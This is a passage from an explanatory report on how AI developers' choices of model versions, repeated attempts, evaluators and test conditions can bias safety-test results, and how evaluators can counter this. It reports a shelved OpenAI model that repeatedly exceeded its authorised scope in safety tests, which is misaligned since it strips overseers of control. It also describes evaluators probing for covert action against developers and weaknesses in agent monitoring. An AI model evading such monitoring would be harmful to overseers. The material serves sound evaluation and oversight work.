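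| Working days | Unsafe systems caught, out of 100 | Unsafe share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 68 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 44 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 8.9% |

A two-day test removes little of the original 10% risk. Shortening the test would matter less if automated tests found most hazards on the first day, as OpenAI's reply implies, and more if the evaluator needed the first week to set up its equipment. An evaluator could estimate the effect by recording when it found each hazard in its longer tests. If it found many of them in the last week, a pass after three days would deserve much less trust.

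### With or without safeguards

A developer can submit a model with its usual safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or without them. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly evaluate the models' capabilities. This is reassuring, since a developer that only wanted a good result would probably leave the safeguards on. But it is unclear from "frequently" how often developers refuse, or whether the evaluator sometimes prefers to test the product as customers will use it.

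Tests with and without safeguards measure different risks. Suppose 100 systems have a dangerous capability and safeguards reliably block it in 80 of them. For ordinary customers, only the other 20 are unsafe. An evaluator that tested without safeguards and caught 90% of dangerous capabilities would fail 90 systems, 72 of which would have been safe as released. But if someone stole the models or found a way to disable the safeguards, all 100 would be unsafe, and the test without safeguards would be more useful.

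Passing a test with safeguards on therefore doesn't show that the same model would pass without them. This matters if a developer gives selected customers a version with fewer restrictions or uses one internally. Under the EU code, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and tests should also check whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

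### The release that OpenAI stopped

One case of pre-screening became public in September 2026, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that OpenAI had authorised.

Outsiders could learn that OpenAI's private tests can stop a planned release, even when stopping it is presumably expensive. They also learned that the model had repeatedly exceeded its authority. That is hazardous behaviour, so it is stronger evidence that the model was unsafe than a fail result alone. If outsiders knew only that a system had failed a test with the error rates in the example, they would put the chance that it was unsafe at 50%.

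But outsiders can't judge how accurate the private tests are from one rejected model. OpenAI may catch nearly every unsafe model, or it may have caught an obvious case and missed several subtle ones. Outsiders don't know how many other versions it tested, how many failed, or how often it repeated a test after a bad result. They also can't conclude that the rejected model is out of use, because a company can use a model internally without releasing it.

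If OpenAI later releases a similar model, an announcement that it passed won't show whether engineers removed the cause of the behaviour, trained a new model from scratch, or tuned the old one against the same tests.

OpenAI could make the episode much more informative by giving the shelved version to UK AISI or CAISI without telling the testers what it had found. If the testers missed the behaviour, that would show their tests can pass a model that its own developer considers too unreliable to release. Finding the behaviour would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI's own tests had already caught it.

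## How can the rules of a test allow for selected and repeated attempts?

An evaluator can't see how many versions of a system a developer trained, or whether the developer removed a fault or only hid it, but it does write the rules of its own test. It can demand more from developers that try repeatedly, reveal less after each attempt, keep the questions secret, or recheck some systems at random. With most of these rules, the evaluator either rejects more safe systems or spends more on testing.

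### Correcting for the number of attempts

In the example of 1,000 systems, ten independent attempts raise an unsafe system's chance of passing from 10% to 65%. To keep the total at 10%, the evaluator needs a test that the system passes with probability $p$ on each attempt, where

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.10$$

This gives a $p$ of about 1.05%. A common shortcut, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 10% by the number of attempts to get 1%, and it is valid even if the attempts aren't independent.

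Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that unsafe systems average 50 and safe ones 75.6, as in the earlier example. The correction raises the cutoff from 62.8 to 73.1, which lowers a safe system's chance of passing on a single attempt from 90% to 60%. This hardly affects a developer that uses all ten attempts, because its safe system will almost certainly pass at least once. But a developer that tests a safe system only once now has a 40% chance of failing, because the cutoff was raised to account for repeated attempts by other developers.

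The evaluator can share the burden more fairly by making each further attempt harder. For example, it could set the first cutoff so that 5% of unsafe systems pass and the second so that 2.5% pass, halving the figure each time. The total share of unsafe systems that pass then can't exceed 10%, however often a developer tries. The cutoff starts at 66.4 and rises to 69.6 on the second attempt and 72.4 on the third. A safe system fails its first attempt 18% of the time.

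The rules can also require averaging all of a system's scores, so that a lucky second score has to make up for a bad first one. Even if the developer can make unlimited attempts and stops as soon as the average exceeds 62.8, an unsafe system has only an 11.6% chance of ever passing.

| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass, one attempt | Up to ten attempts | Safe systems that fail, one attempt | Up to ten attempts |
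|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10% | 65% | 10% | almost none |
| Correction for ten attempts | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Allowance halves each time | 5% | 9.7% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Average of all scores so far | 10% | 11.6% | 10% | almost none |

Pooling does best here, but it makes sense only if every score comes from the same system. Suppose a system scores 45, its engineers repair a real fault, and the new version scores 75. The average is 60, so the repaired system fails because of a fault it no longer has. When the system changes between attempts, it is more suitable to correct for the number of versions submitted.

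The simplest rule is to cap the number of attempts. If each system gets one attempt, both error rates stay at 10%, but the 90 safe systems that fail can't be retested. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a new system, since a developer could make a trivial change and submit the result under another name.

Caps, corrections and pooling all limit the developer's choice of how many attempts to make, and pooling also stops the developer from reporting only the best one. These rules protect only against lucky results. If the test misses a hazard every time, averaging the scores makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict.

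### Limiting what each attempt reveals

A developer can also use the score from one attempt to guide the next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that makes this harder. They had in mind competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants submit answers to a fixed set of questions and the organiser keeps the correct answers secret. Their method, the Ladder, has four steps:

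1. The organiser calculates the score of a new submission.
2. It compares this score with the participant's best published score.
3. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the participant the old best score again.

With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 80, submissions that score 74, 79.5 and 80.8 all get a reply of 80, and one that scores 82.3 gets 82. Participants therefore can't learn from small changes in score, many of which are due to luck.

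Blum and Hardt prove that after $k$ submissions scored on $n$ questions, the published best score is very likely to be within a constant multiple of

$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true performance of the best submission so far. This holds even if the participant uses every earlier reply to design the next submission. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can improve only about 100 times between 0 and 100, so there are relatively few sequences of replies that a participant could receive. Each sequence leads to a particular series of submissions, and a large enough set of questions will score nearly all of them accurately.

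The number of submissions, $k$, matters much less than it does on an ordinary leaderboard, where the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. But the guarantee is loose. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the theorem still allows an error of more than 15 percentage points, and many safety tests have far fewer questions.

The Ladder did much better than this when Blum and Hardt attacked it. Their attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. If the leaderboard uses 4,000 questions and shows exact scores, 1,000 random submissions are enough to produce a final entry that scores about 61% but is right only half the time on new questions. With the Ladder, each new best score makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker collected few useful submissions and the bias stayed small.

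Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error. The ranking hardly changed, but little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it helps. The exact ranking also meant little, because after a Bonferroni correction they could distinguish only two of the next nine submissions from the leader.

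The Ladder limits tuning against the test, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing the luckiest of many versions. Blum and Hardt prove that an error of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ is unavoidable even if the developer chooses all its submissions in advance, so an evaluator who uses a cutoff still needs to correct for the number of attempts. Developers can also get more feedback by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a participant had ten accounts, the test would need to be about ten times as long.

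A bare pass or fail gives developers even less information than the Ladder does, but after a safety test, engineers need details to repair a fault. If an evaluator withholds the prompts that produced dangerous answers, fewer systems will pass falsely because they were tuned to the test, but some developers will be unable to fix their systems. The evaluator could instead describe the kind of hazard it found and use new prompts next time. Bertran and colleagues' experiment with AI agents suggests that less detailed feedback need not slow ordinary development much.

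### Hidden and random tests

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but the developer may still know which kinds of task the test covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer with limited resources that builds whichever system will score highest. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, work on anything else adds nothing to the score. For example, a developer that knows the test covers only chemistry and hacking does not raise its score by making its system less deceptive. The paper proves that when the list omits tasks that matter, no way of scoring it can guarantee the best result for society.

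Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection. The developer doesn't know what the collection contains, so its best strategy is to do well on average across the tasks it might contain, giving more weight to the more likely ones. If the developer thinks the evaluator may test for deception, it has a reason to address deception, even if the evaluator has never thought of testing for it.

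The benefit depends on how well the developer's beliefs match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss to society} \le 4B \times TV$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two systems' performance on any task. $TV$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each task's real importance and the weight the developer gives it.

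Suppose chemical weapons, biological weapons, hacking and deception are equally important. A developer that gives deception a weight of 20% and divides the rest equally has a $TV$ of 0.05, so the loss is at most 20% of $B$. If the developer is sure that the evaluator never tests for deception, $TV$ is 0.25 and the limit is $B$. The loss could never exceed $B$ anyway, so the theorem offers no protection against a developer that knows about such a large gap.

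Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam for AI models. From 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions, they estimated how much each question depends on eight underlying skills. They then created a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of them, which required four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

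When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the skills those tasks required, and publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't solve the problem. When the evaluator chose a task at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. The advantage was smaller for developers that knew about fewer skills. The experiment used real questions and answers but no real developer, so it illustrates the theory without showing how companies would respond.

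Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with language models as some of the participants. In the simulation, moving from public to private benchmarks brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can also train on tasks much like the hidden ones. A system may then pass a hidden test and still fail at less familiar tasks.

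### Noise, leaks and the right to know the standard

A single random task is a poor basis for judging a system. If task scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average score on $k$ tasks drawn from a large collection has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The table applies this to a test that requires safe answers to at least 90% of its questions. One system answers safely 88% of the time and should fail, while another answers safely 92% of the time and should pass.

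| Questions drawn | Chance that the 88% system passes | Chance that the 92% system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41% | 32% |
| 100 | 33% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% |

Small random tests therefore increase both errors for systems near the cutoff. Longer tests reduce the noise, but they also reveal more to developers that see the tasks afterwards. In Truong and colleagues' model of repeated testing, the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and gradually learns what the evaluator actually tests. After $t$ rounds of $k$ tasks, the loss to society is at most

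$$4B \times \frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that exist. The limit reaches $B$, and so becomes useless, once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist. With 400 possible tasks, this takes 134 rounds at one task per round but only 5 rounds at 32 tasks per round.

An evaluator can offset the leak by finding gaps in its test and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these gaps through users' reports of failures and systematic reviews of what the test covers. In their simulation of 200 rounds, the harm from leaks kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its test, but peaked and then declined if it made regular corrections. Faster corrections let the evaluator use more tasks per round.

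They also give a formula for the best number of tasks, but it isn't suitable for a pass-or-fail test of individual questions. If the evaluator replaces a tenth of its test each round, there are 400 possible tasks and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the formula gives a best number of about two. The average score on two tasks has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The formula weights the variance of the score equally with the loss from narrow training, whereas an evaluator with a cutoff would usually care much more about the variance.

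Secret tests also create a fairness problem. A company that has spent heavily on a system can reasonably expect to know what standard it must meet, and it can't challenge a false fail if it never sees the evidence. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests can be harder for outsiders to check. Developers that participate frequently also learn more about the hidden tasks than newcomers do.

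*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes between publishing test questions, which can speed up tuning, and publishing procedures, which can improve accountability without exposing questions still in use. An evaluator could announce the hazards it covers, its cutoff, how it draws and grades questions, and how often its verdict changes when it repeats a test. It could publish questions once it stops using them. A developer whose system fails could request a second random sample of questions, which the evaluator would pool with the first.

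### Choosing a test with different errors

Secrecy can also help against pre-screening, because a developer that doesn't know the evaluator's method can't copy it in private. An evaluator may catch more of what the developer missed by using a different test, even a less accurate one.

In the earlier example, 10 unsafe systems passed the developers' private test. A second test with 90% sensitivity catches only 4.5 of them if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the private test, while one with 70% sensitivity and independent errors catches 7. If both second tests have a specificity of 90%, the independent one also rejects 81 safe systems, about 40 more than the correlated one. Catching 2.5 more unsafe systems could justify those extra rejections if a false pass is catastrophic, but probably not if the hazard is minor.

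To choose a test that differs from the developer's, an evaluator needs to know how the developer tests its systems. The evaluator could require the developer to describe its private tests with each submission, then choose a different method without announcing it. If a developer relied on automated conversations, for example, the evaluator might have experts examine the model's internal activity. Using a different method makes pre-screening less useful for getting unsafe systems through, unless both methods miss the same hazard.

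### A stricter standard for developers that can fake results

So far, the evaluator has tried to stop developers from manipulating the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a test whose designer expects some manipulation and sets the standard accordingly. The main example is a carmaker that can make its cars look cleaner during an emissions test. Faking a bigger improvement costs more money. The carmaker decides how much to fake after the regulator announces the rules.

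Suppose an AI system is safe if its true score is at least 60 out of 100, true scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and passing is worth \$1 billion to the developer. If faking each extra point costs \$50 million, a developer would pay for up to 20 points. With a cutoff of 60, every system with a true score of 40 or more could pass.

The evaluator can solve this by raising the cutoff to 80. The developer of a system just below 60 would then have to spend more than \$1 billion on faking to pass, so it gives up. The developer of a safe system with a true score of 70 can pass by faking 10 points for \$500 million. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because faking lets safe systems meet a standard that would otherwise be too strict. The evaluator makes no errors, but some developers of safe systems waste a lot of money.

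When faking is cheaper, the evaluator can't avoid errors. At \$20 million a point, faking the maximum score of 100 for a system just below 60 costs about \$800 million, which is still less than the roughly \$1 billion a pass is worth. The best test therefore gives that system an almost 20% chance of passing without faking. Its developer then expects to gain about \$200 million, the same as it would gain by paying \$800 million for a certain pass. Systems with lower scores get a smaller chance, and those below 50 get none.

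If faking is even easier, the evaluator must also reject some safe systems at random, because a guaranteed pass would tempt developers of very unsafe systems to fake. The table applies the paper's solution to the example, assuming that the evaluator considers a mistake worse the further the system is from 60.

| Cost of faking one point | Unsafe systems that pass with a simple cutoff of 60 | Unsafe systems that pass the best test | Safe systems that fail the best test |
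|---|---|---|---|
| \$50 million | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| \$20 million | 83% | 1.7% | 0% |
| \$10 million | 100% | 13% | 20% |

If faking a good result takes no effort, the evaluator learns nothing useful from the test. The evaluator would then have to approve all systems or reject them all, depending on whether the average one is good enough. Tuning an AI system to a known test may be almost this easy, which is another reason to make faking harder by keeping the questions secret.

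Few governments would want to approve low-scoring systems by lottery, and doing so would be hard to defend when the hazard is catastrophic. A lottery also requires the evaluator to have a good estimate of the cost of faking. Raising the standard is easier to implement, and it is enough by itself when faking is expensive.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that evaluators can do better if they can detect how much a developer has faked, because they can then trust a good result less when there are signs of manipulation. To take full advantage of this, an evaluator needs more than two grades, so that it can mark a result down without failing it.

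A developer can sometimes get a better result without faking anything, by choosing the most flattering of several equivalent versions. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers online platforms that can show the same harmful material with different wording, captions or thumbnails, some of which get a better score from an automated detector. It proposes giving every version the worst score in its group, so that switching between versions gains nothing. In one example, where the platform's average harm score may not exceed 0.20, scoring each version separately gave no useful limit on how much harmful content the platform could show, while the worst-score rule limited it to 23.5%.

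An AI evaluator could do the same with settings or prompts that shouldn't affect a system's safety. The rule reduces false passes but can greatly increase false fails when scores depend on luck. If a safe system has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten equivalent settings, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. Averaging several runs in each setting before taking the worst average would reduce this problem.

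### Random audits on a limited budget

An evaluator that can't test everything thoroughly could give each system a routine test and choose some of those that pass for a closer audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, calculate how often it would need to do this. Their examples concern loan applicants who can improve their finances or lie about them, but a developer that can repair a system or fake a good result faces a similar choice. Faking doesn't pay if

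$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{loss if caught} \ge \text{gain from faking}$$

In a version of their example with dollar amounts, passing is worth \$1 billion, an honest repair costs \$600 million and faking costs \$200 million, so faking saves \$400 million. If a developer caught faking loses the pass and pays a \$1 billion penalty, it loses \$2 billion in total, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If an audit catches 90% of fakes, the evaluator has to audit about 22% of systems to reach that 20% chance.

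Auditors sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers, so more auditing isn't always better. If they wrongly accuse 10% of the honest developers they audit, auditing 22% of the 900 safe systems produces about 20 false accusations, while auditing all of them produces 90. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters faking. A larger penalty would deter faking with even fewer audits, but it would do more harm to each wrongly accused developer.

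The best audit rate also depends on what a developer claims. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a principal, such as a benefits agency, that announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. Suppose a developer with a weak safety result can earn \$100 million honestly, and the penalty for a false claim is \$2 billion. To deter false claims, an evaluator whose audits catch every false claim would have to audit 45% of claims worth \$1 billion but only 10% of those worth \$300 million. Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting the rates. An evaluator could therefore publish its audit rates and keep secret only which systems it will audit.

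The evaluator also has to decide which hazards to examine. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that shifts its failures to the areas that auditors examine least. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using *security games*, mathematical models that have helped US authorities randomise airport patrols and assign air marshals to flights. The evaluator would divide its reviewers among areas such as medicine, law and coding, taking into account how likely failures are and how much harm they could do. It would randomise the assignments so that developers couldn't predict where the reviewers would look.

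Suppose neglecting a hacking hazard saves a developer \$300 million, neglecting a chemical hazard saves \$100 million, and getting caught costs \$1 billion. If audits catch 90% of faults, the evaluator must audit 33% of systems for hacking and 11% for chemical hazards to deter neglect. An evaluator with enough staff for one audit per two systems can deter both. If it used all its audits on hacking, developers could neglect the chemical hazard without being caught. Kim, Choo and colleagues acknowledge that these gains and harms are difficult to estimate, especially for rare disasters.

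Random audits make it riskier for developers to fake a routine test or neglect a hazard they expect the evaluator to ignore. They reduce false passes by catching unsafe systems and by encouraging developers to repair them. But they can't reach a system the developer never submits, and how well they deter developers depends on the penalties the evaluator can impose. If testing is voluntary and the developer in the first audit example can lose only its \$1 billion pass, the evaluator has to audit 44% of systems instead of 22%.

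## Who should choose the version, the test conditions and the evaluator?

Stricter cutoffs and secret questions reduce what a developer gains from its choices, but the developer still makes those choices. A more direct approach is to let someone else decide when a test is due, which copy of the system the evaluator examines and who the evaluator is. The best evidence for this approach comes from factories in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

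### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution in its air and waste water. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submits no audit risks closure. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (\$480) per audit, when the work would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

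Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something different. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
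- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row is based on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as exceeding it.

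| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

In the terms used for AI tests, the audit's sensitivity rose from about 35% to 86%. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

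About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Better testing therefore lowered the base rate of violations as well as detecting more of them.

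The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues expect the effects to depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them, and repeat checks help less if lenient auditors keep getting hired. The accuracy bonus probably helped on its own, but the evidence for that is not experimental.

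The new rules also left plants with some control. They knew when the auditor would visit, so they could run their pollution-control equipment harder that day. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that share.

### Shopping for a rating

A company that chooses its own evaluator can benefit even if every evaluator is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a company selling a financial asset that asks several credit rating agencies how likely the asset is to pay out, then publishes the best rating. If the asset is simple, the agencies largely agree and the company gains little. If it is complex, their ratings differ more, so the highest is further from the truth.

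This is the winner's curse again. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score is about 1.7 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about 8.5 points too high. Investors who take the published rating at face value will pay too much.

AI systems are probably closer to the complex assets. If a developer can approach three evaluators, each with the error rates in the example of 1,000 systems, and show only a pass, the result is the same as allowing three independent attempts at one test. About 27 of the 100 unsafe systems pass, instead of 10. A public list of every evaluator the developer approached would let readers account for this selection, as a register of tests would.

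Evaluators may also become more lenient to win business. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

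Choosing a lenient evaluator can do more damage than reporting a lucky score. Suppose one evaluator catches 90% of unsafe systems and another catches 50%. If all developers choose the second, 50 out of 100 unsafe systems pass instead of 10, and the unsafe share of passes rises from 1.2% to 5.8%. Correcting for the number of attempts wouldn't help, because each developer needs only one attempt.

### Cars chosen by their makers

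European car testing shows what can happen when the manufacturer supplies the sample. A carmaker needs official approval for each new type of car before selling it in the European Union. For years, the carmaker supplied the test vehicle and chose and paid the laboratory. It could prepare an unusually efficient car and take advantage of lenient rules on tyres, temperature and other conditions.

The International Council on Clean Transportation's *From Laboratory to Road* reports compared official figures with fuel records from about a million cars. Cars emitted roughly 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40% more by the mid-2010s. Some gap is normal because drivers use air conditioning and get stuck in traffic. But the laboratory test hardly changed in those years, so a large part of the increase probably came from carmakers learning to exploit it.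 It is hard to establish how much of this came from the choice of car and how much from the choice of conditions.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for cars in 2017, along with road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. Makers still choose the laboratory for the original approval, but not which of their cars inspectors later test.

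In 2024, the Commission published fuel-meter data for cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, around half the earlier gap. The new laboratory test produced higher official figures, which probably accounts for much of the change, so the data can't show how much the later checks contributed. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed, and choosing a more typical car to test would not correct that assumption.

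### Deciding when an AI test is due

A rule could require a test whenever an AI developer finishes a training run above a certain size, begins using a model internally or prepares to release one. The developer's private expectations about the result would then not affect whether it submits the model. If every developer complied, $s_u$ and $s_s$ would both be 1, and the unsafe share of passes in the example would return to 1.2%.

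Gujarat's experience suggests that compliance would be incomplete. The plants that submitted no audit usually claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them, and the regulator had no definitive list of the plants it covered. An AI evaluator would need a list of large training runs that didn't depend entirely on developers' reports, perhaps drawn from data centre operators. Developers could also keep a model just below the size threshold, or make a smaller model more capable after training.

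Automatic triggers would bring in many systems that pose little danger, and each test uses staff who could be examining something riskier. Giving all systems a short first test and only a random sample a longer one would reduce the staff time needed. A trigger is less likely to delay release if it applies when internal use begins rather than just before release, because the test may then finish before the developer is ready to sell the model.

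### Drawing the copies to test

The evaluator could also choose which checkpoints of a model to test. The developer would log every checkpoint it saved during training, and the evaluator would draw some at random. Suppose 4 of a developer's 20 checkpoints are unsafe. If the developer picks one to submit, it can avoid all four. If the evaluator draws five, it has a 72% chance of getting at least one unsafe checkpoint, and a 67% chance of detecting at least one with a test that has 90% sensitivity.

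Testing five of the 20 copies instead of one makes a false fail more likely. Even if all 20 are safe, a test with 90% specificity will wrongly fail at least one of the five about 41% of the time, assuming independent errors. A fail should therefore lead to a closer look instead of automatic rejection. An early copy may also be unsafe because of a fault that engineers later repaired, so the evaluator would still have to test the final version.

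Whoever relies on the test would also need proof that the tested version is the one the public gets. OpenAI's practice has varied. In a survey reply published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for launch. But NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reports that the company ran its own safety evaluations of o1 on nearly final versions. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the later changes were too minor to make the model significantly more capable, but accepted that the company could have explained the difference more clearly.

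He may well have been right, but outsiders had to take the developer's word for it. A digital fingerprint would be stronger evidence. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. The evaluator could record the fingerprint of the model it tested and compare it with that of the model on the developer's servers at release. The record should also cover the instructions and filters around the model, because a developer can use these to change the model's behaviour without changing the model itself.

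Customers who use a model over the internet can't calculate its fingerprint, so an inspector would need access to the servers. Even harmless changes would alter the fingerprint, including some that only make the model cheaper to run. If each change required a new test lasting 20 working days, developers might put off useful fixes. Developers could instead report each change, and the evaluator could retest a random sample.

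The test conditions are harder to hand over, because the developer often knows best how to get good performance from its model. A model usually runs in a *harness*, software that gives it tools and lets it carry out a task in steps. OpenAI warns that a standard harness can understate a model's ability by leaving out features that help it, and says the choice of harness made a material difference to GPT-5.5's results in simulated cyberattacks. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer gains from a weak harness. The evaluator could require the developer's best harness, try its own as well, and judge the system by the more dangerous result. This would take more testing time. Using the more dangerous of two noisy results would also fail more safe systems by chance, so the evaluator would have to adjust its cutoff to compensate.

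### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic has given researchers from METR employee-level access, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

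| Evaluator | What it examines | Who picks the material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Apollo and OpenAI agree on the models, periods and questions |
| METR | Behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
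| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI selects the models and provides the tests, results and documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI promises "deep access", without much public detail |

METR has the most freedom to choose, since it can sample checkpoints and records from the training run and design its own experiments. The arrangement is an early trial of letting an evaluator select the material it tests. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, on whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise dangerous behaviour, was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) appeared.

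Time is also limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and that Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. He welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but argues that their access is nowhere near an employee's. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

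OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

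Choosing which employees to interview can matter as much as choosing which model to test. Suppose 5 of 100 employees know about a serious problem. If Apollo interviewed 20 employees at random, it would have a 68% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If the company chose the 20, it could leave out all five, perhaps unintentionally, for example by choosing senior staff who don't see the day-to-day results.

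### Who may publish, and who pays

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

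Apollo's terms are better for readers than those of a pilot earlier in 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

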